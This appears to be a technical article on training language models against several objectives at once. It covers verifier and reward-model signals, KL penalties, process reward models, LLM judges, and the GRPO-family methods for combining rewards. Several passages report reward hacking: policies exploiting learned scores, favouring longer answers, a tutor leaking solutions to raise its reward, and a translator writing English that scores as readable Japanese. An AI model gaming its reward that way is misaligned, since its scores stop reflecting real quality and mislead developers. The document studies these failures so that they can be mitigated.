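# Aligning language models to several objectives at once with verifiable and non-verifiable rewards

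## Checkable and subjective rewards, and why one model needs both

Multi-objective alignment means training or steering a language model toward several objectives at once, such as accuracy, helpfulness and honesty. These objectives can conflict, and developers have to measure them in very different ways. A short program can compare a numerical answer with an answer key, but no program can establish whether an explanation was helpful.

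A language model that tutors mathematics, for example, has to get the mathematics right and keep the student working. If it is trained only for correct results, it can score well by simply giving the answer, which leaves the student nothing to do. A tutor trained only to engage students may lead them to a wrong answer. According to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), even models optimised for general helpfulness often reveal solutions too early or miss the student's misconception.

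Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained such a tutor from a model with 7 billion parameters. A second language model played the student, and each problem had a single numerical solution. After every simulated conversation the researchers sampled several final answers from the student model and computed the fraction that matched the known solution, $r_{\text{sol}}$. This is a verifiable reward: a score that comes from checking an output against a reference answer, a test suite or a rule. They also passed the whole conversation to LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate a text. One judge prompt asked whether the tutor had leaked the answer, another whether its guidance was helpful. The second score, $r_{\text{ped}}$, was 1 if every judgement was favourable and 0 otherwise. It is a non-verifiable reward, a stand-in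 for human judgement. The two together gave

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a conversation that any judge rejects.

If a tutor gives the answer away and the student model then gets it right every time, the tutor earns a reward of $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for doing so. A tutor that only hints, and whose student succeeds 60% of the time, earns 0.6. Hinting therefore earns more only when $\lambda$ is above 0.4.

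Neither reward produced a good tutor by itself. Before training, the tutor leaked the solution in 29.3% of conversations and raised the student's solve rate by 11.3 percentage points. Training on the checkable reward alone ($\lambda = 0$) increased the gain in solve rate to 36.2 points, but it also increased leakage to 89.5%. Training without the solve-rate reward reduced leakage to 3.4%, but the gain fell to 7.6 points, below the untrained tutor's. With both rewards, at $\lambda = 1.5$, the gain was 21.2 points and leakage was 5.4%.

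Even the checkable reward is a proxy here, because the program checks what a simulated student answers right after the conversation rather than what a child remembers a month later. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a research review, describes delayed outcomes as closer to learning but noisy and dependent on the simulator.

### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy with parameters $\theta$ that assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training program samples responses, gives each a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and adjusts the parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. The methods below differ mainly in where the reward comes from.

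Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations written by people. Labellers then rank several responses to the same prompt, typically four to nine. Developers use these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that learns to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. The reward model scores responses during reinforcement learning because people could not rate every response that training generates. Its score predicts what labellers would prefer, and it can be wrong.

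Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the reward as

$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ is equivalent to the reference answer for } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

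For programming tasks, the verifier can run the code against test cases. The method needs no human preferences, but it works only on prompts with checkable answers. It also scores only the part it checks, so a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 even if the reasoning before it is muddled.

Many developers prefer a verifier where they can have one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking of such models during large-scale training. In reward hacking, the policy finds responses that raise the score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. Developers cannot avoid reward models for helpfulness or engagement, so those who care about these qualities have to accept a fallible score and limit the damage.

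### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

The usual limit is a penalty on how far the policy moves from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The objective that RLHF maximises is

$$J(\theta) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]}_{\text{expected reward}} \;-\; \beta\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\,]}_{\text{drift from the reference model}}.$$

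The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average: in the first term over the training prompts and the responses that the policy gives to them, in the second over the prompts alone. The drift on each prompt is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely. In the phrase of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the coefficient $\beta$ "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

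The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a prompt with two possible responses, each with probability one half under the reference model, and let the first earn a reward of 1 and the second 0. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy chooses the first 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so more than 99.99% of the time. A third response to which the reference model gave zero probability would stay at zero however high its reward, since the formula multiplies by the reference probability. That property is the protection against reward hacking: Wang and colleagues point out that it keeps training away from degenerate text that the reference model considers essentially impossible, even if the reward model happens to score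 such text highly.

Use of the KL penalty varies considerably. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the most popular form of regularisation in current RLHF implementations. DeepSeek-AI used a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the total drift could grow far beyond what a fixed reference would allow. Yin and colleagues set the coefficient $\beta$ to zero in all their runs, including those with a reward model. A larger reward gain in one study than in another may therefore reflect only a weaker penalty.

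### Weights, scalarisation and the Pareto front

The objective above has room for one reward. With $M$ of them, the simplest course is scalarisation, which turns several rewards into one number, usually by a weighted sum:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y), \qquad w_m \ge 0,\quad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

Each objective weight $w_m$ sets how much objective $m$ counts relative to the others. The combined reward then replaces $r(x,y)$, and training proceeds as before.

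Four imaginary tutors, each scored from 0 to 1 on accuracy and engagement, help show what a choice of weights can and cannot achieve. The last three columns give the weighted sum when accuracy has a weight of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 and engagement has the remaining weight.

| Model | Accuracy | Engagement | Accuracy weight 0.8 | Accuracy weight 0.5 | Accuracy weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | **0.80** | 0.65 | 0.50 |
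| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | **0.75** | 0.72 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.725 | **0.80** |
| D | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.675 | 0.63 |

Model D is a poor choice under any weights, because B is both more accurate and more engaging. Among A, B and C, a model that is better on one quality is worse on the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Each of them is the best choice under some weighting, so which one a developer should want depends on values and can't be determined from the table alone.

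*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) states the general rule that if every weight is positive, any model that maximises the weighted sum lies on the Pareto front. If another model were at least as good on every objective and better on one, it would have a higher sum, so the first model could not have been the maximum. The guarantee weakens when a weight is zero, because it might be possible to improve that objective without making the others worse.

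Some models on the front can't be selected by any weighting, even if they are balanced and worth having. If B is removed from the table, D joins the front because neither A nor C beats it on both qualities. But D has a higher weighted sum than A only when the accuracy weight is below about 0.57, and a higher one than C only when that weight is above 0.625, so no weighting selects D.

The rule also assumes that training finds the true maximum, which real training runs may not do. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with a penalty of $\lambda = 1.25$ raised the solve rate by 29.1 points and leaked 15.1% of solutions. Their tutor with a lower penalty, $\lambda = 1.0$, was worse on both counts, at 24.7 points and 18.4%. A developer who tried only $\lambda = 1.0$ could not have known that a better tutor was available.

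### One reward for each prompt, or several for each response

"Training on verifiable and non-verifiable rewards" can describe two different procedures. The first, routing by prompt, uses the one reward that suits each prompt, such as a verifier for mathematics or a reward model for chat. The second, combining per response, scores the same response on several objectives and merges the scores, as in the tutor's formula.

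In the second reinforcement learning stage of its model, DeepSeek-AI routes some rewards by prompt type and combines others on a single response. According to the text accompanying the reward formula, reasoning prompts receive rule-based rewards and general prompts receive a reward model's score, with each general prompt assigned to either the helpfulness data or the safety data. The formula can obscure this routing because it adds a reasoning term, a general term and a language term, as if each response received all three scores. The rewards that the team does merge on a single response are more mechanical. They are a format check and a language-consistency reward, which equals the share of words in the model's written reasoning that belong to the target language.

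When mathematics problems are routed only to a verifier, a correct but tedious solution and a correct and illuminating one both receive a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour the second. The model may learn to be engaging from its chat prompts and carry the habit over to mathematics, but this generalisation isn't guaranteed. Any conflict between objectives arises indirectly, when updates from different prompts push the same parameters in different directions, and the mix of prompts implicitly determines how much weight each objective gets.

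Combining the rewards for each response does favor the illuminating solution. But with equal weights, a correct but tedious answer and a wrong but charming one both score 0.5, so training doesn't favor the correct one. The scales and weights of the rewards matter for every response.

### The MAHALO study: three domains and seven objectives

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) addresses both kinds of reward within one framework, MAHALO ("Multi-Action-Head ALignment with PRM-guided DecOding"). A process reward model (PRM) scores a partial response step by step, and guided decoding uses such scores to choose among possible continuations as the model generates text. The study's training data fits neither description above exactly. Each training example serves one objective,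 but the accuracy and engagement examples in mathematics come from the same set of problems.

The experiments cover three domains. MATH contains 12,500 high-school competition problems, and UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 samples rated on several qualities. Socratic Mind contains 1,362 tutoring dialogues about Python programming, averaging eight turns each.

| Domain | Base model | Objective | How the study scores it |
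|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy | Check of the final answer against the reference |
| | | Engagement | LLM judge calibrated on human labels |
| Human values (UltraFeedback) | Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness | A trained reward model's score for each |
| Python tutoring (Socratic Mind) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy, engagement | A trained PRM's score after a simulated student reply |

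The two base models are open-weight and have about 7 and 8 billion parameters. The model fine-tuned for the human-values experiments is the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B according to the main text, but plain Llama-3.1-8B according to the appendix. All scores are averages over three runs.

A program checks the answer for only one of the seven objectives, accuracy in mathematics. Models score accuracy in tutoring, although it sounds equally objective. A language model first writes the student's next turn, and a trained model then estimates whether the tutor's message was correct and specific enough to act on. The scores for human values also reflect people's judgments only indirectly, because an LLM generated the preference labels in that domain.

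The measure of engagement in mathematics is more firmly tied to human opinion. Annotators labelled 200 solutions as engaging or not, and the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its labels matched theirs 75.8% of the time. The same judge also helped select the training examples for engagement, so a model could improve on this measure by learning what that judge scores highly.

"Engagement" also means different things in different domains. In mathematics, the judge rewards intuitive explanations, relatable examples and clear language, and is instructed to disregard correctness. In the tutoring dialogues, a message is engaging if it gets the student to do a concrete piece of programming now, such as predicting what a line will print. A complete, well-explained solution could therefore count as engaging in mathematics but would not in tutoring.

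## How each objective is turned into a training signal

Developers also use several sources of reward that fall between answer-checking programs and reward models trained on human preferences. The table starts with the most checkable.

| Source of reward | What goes in | What comes out | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule verifier | Response and a reference answer or test cases | Usually 0 or 1 | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form, or accepts a wrong program that the tests miss |
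| Model verifier | Problem, response and reference answer | True or false | Misjudges whether two answers are equivalent or whether the reasoning holds |
| Rubric scored by a judge | Response and a list of weighted criteria | Weighted share of criteria met | Misreads a criterion, or the rubric omits something important |
| Pairwise generative reward model | Response and a rival response | Chance that the response wins | Prefers longer or more confident text |
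| Bradley–Terry reward model | Prompt and response | A score with no fixed scale | Overrates some kinds of text, which the policy then learns to produce |

The AI developer StepFun uses all of these except the last in a single training pipeline. It describes them in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its technical report on a 196-billion-parameter language model.

### Checking an answer with rules or with a model

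In *Step 3.5 Flash*, every prompt with a checkable answer has its own verifier. Rules are enough to check logic puzzles, instructions that a script can test, and code, which runs in a sandbox against test cases. A rule can also return a graded score instead of just right or wrong. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a smaller model that also processes images, includes tasks where the model locates an object in a picture, and the verifier measures how much the predicted box overlaps the true one or how far apart the predicted and true points are.

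Rule verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Test cases, for example, can pass faulty programs. StepFun wrote its own tests for a benchmark of 53 competitive programming problems and ran them on real submissions from the original contests. Every accepted submission passed, but the tests caught only 92.45% of the failed ones, so they would have counted about one faulty program in thirteen as correct. StepFun had based some of these tests on common mistakes, and a less careful test suite would probably miss more.

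Automatic checkers for mathematics are known to reject correct answers. A checker that expects 1/2 may reject 0.5, or the same fraction written in unusual LaTeX, the markup models usually use for formulas. Training then makes a correct solution less likely.

For science and mathematics questions, StepFun uses another language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the verifier. It reads the problem, the response and the reference answer, and has to output true or false. According to the grading prompt in *Step 3.5 Flash*, it should extract the final answer, accept any mathematically equivalent form and tolerate rounding differences. It should then check the reasoning and reject the response if a step contains an error, even if the final answer matches. In an internal comparison over 450 training steps, training with this verifier gave results 2.0% better on average than training with math-verify, a rule-based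 checker. The comparison doesn't show how often either verifier was wrong, and part of the gain may come from the check on reasoning.

That check prevents a correct answer reached by luck from earning full reward, but it loses some of the certainty that makes verifiers attractive. Comparing two numbers gives a definite result, while a model that judges a derivation can reject a valid but unusual one or accept a fluent one that contains an error.

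Developers can reduce such errors by removing questions on which the verifier gives inconsistent results. In *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, StepFun had gpt-oss-120b check each prompt four times and kept only the prompts on which all four checks agreed. It also sampled 24 responses to each prompt and dropped prompts that the model always or never solved. However, the four checks can't catch an error that gpt-oss-120b makes every time.

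### Rubrics, and how much judge error training tolerates

Many questions that people put to a doctor or a lawyer have no single right answer, but an expert can list what a good answer should contain. A rubric is such a list, with a weight for each criterion, and an LLM judge decides whether the response meets each one. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, write the reward as

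$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,V(x,y,c_j)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},$$

where $V$ is 1 if the judge finds that response $y$ meets criterion $c_j$ and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. A response that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medication and −4 for stating a wrong dose. A response that advises emergency care but doesn't ask about medication and states a wrong dose earns $(5-4)/8 = 0.125$, where 8 is the maximum number of points. If the judge misses the dosing error, the same response earns 0.625.

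Finer grades don't necessarily help. StepFun's judge for research reports grades each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that the middle grade often didn't match expert preferences, so the team converts the three grades into two before training.

Plesner and colleagues used more than 11,000 GPU-hours to study how accurate a rubric judge has to be. They screened 52 models as judges and selected twelve. They used these to train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions from the HealthBench dataset, and also trained the largest on legal and financial questions from PRBench. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as reference judges. The researchers measured how closely each training judge matched the reference judges, then had the reference judges grade the trained models. Their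 main measure of the match is the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when a judge accepts too much or rejects too much.

Judges with higher F1 scores did not reliably produce better models. On the full medical evaluation, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 after training with gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b had the higher F1. With Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, as the judge, it scored 0.45. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because Gemma's price per token was lower. Across all three fields, Gemma came within about 1 point of the best judge on average, though the researchers singled it out after seeing the results.

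Training with a very weak judge could lower a model's scores. LFM2 24B had an F1 of only 0.54 as a judge on the hard medical questions, and the smallest model ended well below its starting point after training with it, though the largest model still improved. A judge with a reasonable F1 could also lower scores. Qwen3 8B reached about 0.76 on those questions, the same as Gemma 4 26B, but training with it pushed scores below the untrained baseline.

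This relationship is probably loose because the training algorithm compares the eight responses to a prompt with one another. A judge that overrates all eight equally does no harm, but misjudging one heavily weighted criterion in one response can reverse the ranking. F1 doesn't account for the weights or distinguish between these errors.

Whether the errors follow a pattern probably also matters. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment with coding tests, in which they corrupted the rewards at random. At error rates of up to 20%, validation scores stayed within about 1 point of those from training with clean rewards. Random errors favour any given kind of response about as often as they penalise it, so much of their effect cancels out over many updates. But a judge that consistently prefers long answers pushes every update towards them.

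The title *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The reference judges are also language models and may share biases with the training judges, although two human experts found no errors in 50 sampled Opus verdicts. The researchers did not repeat their runs with controlled random seeds or test whether the trained models had learned to exploit their judges. Their results still give developers good reason to try inexpensive judges, and to choose between judges by training with them rather than by agreement alone.

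### Scores learned from comparisons

When nobody can write down the criteria in advance, people can often still choose the better of two responses. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, the probability that labellers prefer $y^w$ to $y^l$ is

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^w) - r_\phi(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

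Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To train the reward model, developers collect pairs in which $y^w$ won and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^w) - r_\phi(x,y^l)\big)\big],$$

which widens the gap between winners and losers. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 for honesty therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 3 for helpfulness from another reward model.

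Shen and colleagues trained reward models of this type for the three human values in MAHALO. StepFun instead uses a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, this model compares each new response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the new one wins. The team converts that confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses it as the reward. In *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, the reference responses come from a more capable model.

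A win rate can't exceed 1, so the reward flattens once the policy clearly beats the reference. Raising the policy's lead in score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the win rate, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04. This limits what the policy can gain by exploiting the reward model, but if the reference is easy to beat, the reward also barely increases with further improvement.

Prolonged training against a learned score of either type can lead to reward hacking, also called over-optimisation. The risk probably grows as the policy's outputs become less like the text in the reward model's training comparisons. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton as evidence that the score can then diverge from real quality.

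Writing longer answers is a common way for a model to raise its reward without improving quality. Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.001 for every word. A 300-word answer with a true quality of 0.8 scores 1.10, but a 450-word answer with a true quality of 0.7 scores 1.15, so training favours the worse answer. LLM judges can have the same bias, and may also favour whichever response they read first or text that they wrote themselves.

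StepFun's generative reward model lowers its confidence in overlong responses. StepFun also gives zero reward to responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or the wrong language. While the reward model is being trained, another model, MetaRM, checks its reasoning and reduces its reward if it picks the right response for bad reasons. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that adding MetaRM improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark over 200 training steps in StepFun's internal tests. Most of these measures target known faults, so they offer little protection against new ones.

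### Scoring each step of a mathematical solution

A single score at the end of a ten-step solution doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, but training one requires labels for individual steps. In early work, people wrote these labels by hand, which is expensive.

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, automated the labelling of steps. As Shen and colleagues describe it, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and each completion is called a rollout. The step counts as correct if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, and incorrect otherwise. This rule is lenient. If the model reaches the right answer from a poor step only one time in five, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is still $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%.

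MAHALO's value target is more graded, and combines the quality of a step with the chance that it leads to a correct answer. For step $t$ of a solution that ends at step $n$, the target is

$$V_t^{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(r_t + \gamma^{\,n-t} z\Big)^{(m)}.$$

Here $r_t$ is a reward for the step itself, and $z$ is 1 if the rollout's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the credit for a success that is many steps away. The superscript $(m)$ marks the rollout, because rollouts can differ in length and outcome. Shen and colleagues used five rollouts for each step and set $\gamma$ to 0.9.

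Take a step with a reward of 0.8, from which three of five rollouts reach the correct answer, each after three more steps. The discounted credit for a correct answer is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the target is

$$0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.729 = 1.237.$$

If none of the rollouts had succeeded, the target would be 0.8. If the three successes had each needed ten more steps, it would be about 1.01. The reported average solution is nine to twelve steps long, so the target for an early step depends mainly on how sound the step looks, while the target for a late step depends much more on whether the answer is correct. The target is also higher when the route to a correct answer is shorter.

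The researchers then trained a PRM to predict these targets by minimising the squared error. They started from an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and changed only the small output network that produces the score. The existing PRM also supplied the step rewards $r_t$. Mathematical accuracy is the only objective in the study with a true verifier, but its training signal is still partly a learned score because a program checks only $z$.

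The study describes this procedure somewhat inconsistently. An appendix gives a different target, the discounted sum of the rewards for the current and later steps, which the researchers used to compare discount factors. The appendix doesn't make clear which target produced the main results.

### Step labels for subjective goals

For goals such as engagement and honesty, Shen and colleagues replace the final check with a judge or a reward model. They distinguish three cases, based on whether the task has clear steps and whether rollouts are practical to run.

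Engagement in mathematics has clear steps and cheap rollouts. From each step, a model writes eight different completions, and the LLM judge labels each full solution as engaging or not. The step counts as engaging if more than half of its completions do:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if more than } M/2 \text{ of the } M \text{ rollouts are judged engaging} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

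With eight rollouts, that means at least five. This produced about 11,800 step labels. The judge always reads a finished solution, as it did when the researchers adjusted it to human labels. The vote somewhat reduces the effect of the judge's random errors.

Tutoring also has clear steps, since each turn of the dialogue can count as one, but a real rollout would need a student to continue the conversation. The researchers therefore cut recorded dialogues off after a random tutor turn and had the judge label the conversation up to that point. This takes much less work, but each label rests on a single judgement, made without the student's reaction to the last message.

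General questions have no natural steps. For helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, the researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models on complete responses and then applied them to unfinished ones. This is the weakest approximation, because the models were not trained to score unfinished responses. An answer may score badly halfway through only because its most useful part comes later. Another may score well for honesty because it opens by admitting uncertainty, then go on to invent a source. A rollout would reveal both outcomes, and the instructions to a judge could at least state that the text is incomplete. The paper's introduction criticises earlier methods for also using models trained on whole responses to make decisions about partial ones.

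### How closely the labels match human opinion

The labels for engagement in mathematics depend on a judge that matched human labels 75.8% of the time. Voting improves on this only if the judge's errors are independent. In that case, if all eight completions of a step are engaging and the judge labels each correctly with probability 0.758, at least five of the eight votes will be right about 90% of the time. But if the judge mistakes a cheerful tone for a good explanation, it can make the same mistake on all eight completions, and the vote won't correct it.

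Shen and colleagues report that the PRM they trained on these labels is 92.5% accurate. This accuracy is measured against the judge's labels, which can be wrong. If the two percentages applied to the same examples and the errors were independent, the PRM would agree with a person only about 72% of the time. Human ratings of the final solutions are a separate check on the results of training, not on the step labels.

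Tutoring labels are weaker still. Students rated from 0 to 6 how much the tutoring approach had improved their understanding, and the researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as engagement. The judge, GPT-4o, had an accuracy of 0.80 on the 80 samples used to adjust it and 0.66 on 80 separate test samples. With so few test samples, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.76. The mathematics judge may also do worse on new samples, and the study mentions no separate test set that would show this.

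The students rated whole sessions, while the judge had to label dialogues cut off partway through, and an engaging session can contain dull turns. The PRM trained on about 5,000 of these engagement labels reached a test accuracy of 0.81, and the one trained on about 8,000 labels for tutoring accuracy reached 0.70. The researchers also used these PRMs to select training examples for the tutor, so errors in the labels could carry over to the tutor.

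Shen and colleagues tested how much a faulty PRM matters by having one choose the steps of mathematical solutions and replacing some of its choices with random ones. When half the choices were random, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.5% and engagement from 71.9% to 59.8%, so they kept 94.9% and 83.2% of their original values. These percentages understate the loss, because a model without any guidance already reaches 68.5% accuracy and 51.3% engagement. Relative to those baselines, accuracy lost about half of the benefit of guidance and engagement lost almost three-fifths. The experiment covers only random errors, whereas a PRM with a consistent bias would steer every solution the same way.

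### One process reward model for all seven objectives

Training and storing a separate PRM for each objective becomes cumbersome as the number of objectives grows. Shen and colleagues therefore also trained a single PRM on data for all seven objectives, 168,514 examples in total. They converted every label to 1 or 0. In the human-values data, they labeled the preferred response in each pair 1 and the other 0. For mathematics, they rescaled the value targets and set those above 0.85 to 1.

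Guiding generation with this unified PRM improved on the unguided model for all seven objectives. The unified PRM often came close to the best specialised PRM for an objective but never beat it. A developer who can't train seven separate PRMs would therefore lose relatively little by using the unified one.

The conversion to a common format discards information, which may explain part of the gap. A mathematical step just above the threshold gets the same label as an excellent one. In a preference pair, one response is labeled good and the other bad, even if the preferred one is mediocre and only slightly better. The examples, as described, also aren't labeled by objective. The unified PRM would then give each response one general score rather than seven separate ones. One score is enough to improve all the objectives together, but a user who wanted more honesty, even if it meant less helpfulness,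 would still need separate scores.

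## Adding rewards that have different scales

A developer with a separate score for each objective has to combine those scores before training can use them. In a weighted sum, the weights reflect the relative influence of each objective only if the rewards vary by similar amounts. Suppose a model writes four responses to a mathematics problem. A verifier marks each answer 0 or 1, a reward model scores how much people would like the explanation, and the developer weights the two rewards equally. The last three columns of the table use standardised rewards, calculated by subtracting each reward's mean over the four responses and dividing by its sample standard deviation.

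| Response | Verifier | Reward model | Plain sum | Verifier, standardised | Reward model, standardised | Sum of standardised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.24 | **1.11** |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | −4 | −3 | 0.87 | −1.20 | −0.33 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | 6 | **6** | −0.87 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.24 | −1.11 |

The plain sum ranks response 3 first although its answer is wrong. The verifier's scores differ by at most 1 and the reward model's by up to 10, so the sums rank the responses in the same order as the reward model. After standardisation, response 1 ranks first, as it is correct and has a fairly high score from the reward model. Response 3 still ranks above response 2, which is correct but has a very low score from the reward model, because standardising gives the two rewards equal weight and doesn't prioritise correctness.

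### Stated weight and effective weight

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses. The program then computes an advantage for each response, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

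Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. With several rewards, developers usually replace $r_j$ with the weighted sum. The division then standardizes the spread of the total, but it doesn't change how much each reward contributes relative to the others.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely the advantage follows each reward $R_i$:

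$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ and $\sigma$ that of the sum. For uncorrelated rewards this is simply $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Two such rewards with spreads of 5 and 1 have correlations of 0.98 and 0.20 with the advantage. In the four-response example, the reward model's correlation is 0.99 and the verifier's is −0.45, because the two rewards disagree. The update would favour wrong answers even though the developer gave correctness half the weight.

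A reward's effective weight is therefore roughly its stated weight multiplied by its spread among responses to the same prompt. In the example, the spreads are 0.58 and 4.16, so the verifier has about 12% of the effective weight. That share shifts during training as the spreads change. *SAW* (2026) reports that when a model learned to call software tools under equal weights, the correctness reward soon levelled off while the format reward was still changing.

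Ichihara and colleagues showed the consequences in machine translation by training models of about 3 billion parameters on two rewards: BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and a readability score. GRPO raised the readability of Llama-3.2-3B's Japanese translations from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered their accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to write simple English, which scored as very readable Japanese. When it translated into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training.

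Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Only 5.6% of its outputs were not in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred its Chinese translations to the untrained model's in 71.7% of comparisons, against 33.2% for GRPO's. But much of this gap arose because the rewards did not penalise text in the wrong language. When the researchers added such a penalty, GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%.

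They also tried rescaling each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation from an older dataset. This worked almost as well, which suggests that having a sensible scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. But fixed values can become unsuitable when the prompts change, and the means and standard deviations differed between domains.

### How GRPO loses information and what GDPO changes

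In *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that GRPO can also give the same advantages to quite different sets of rewards. Suppose two responses each receive two rewards of 0 or 1. Their advantages are −0.707 and 0.707 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues argue that a response that satisfies both rewards should receive a larger advantage than one that satisfies only one.

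Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), has three steps. For response $j$ to prompt $i$:

1. Standardise each reward $k$ within the group: $A_k^{(i,j)} = \big(r_k^{(i,j)} - \operatorname{mean}_i(r_k)\big)/\operatorname{std}_i(r_k)$.
2. Take the weighted sum: $A^{(i,j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)}$.
3. Standardise over all responses in the training batch: $\hat{A}^{(i,j)} = \big(A^{(i,j)} - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)\big)/\big(\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon\big)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

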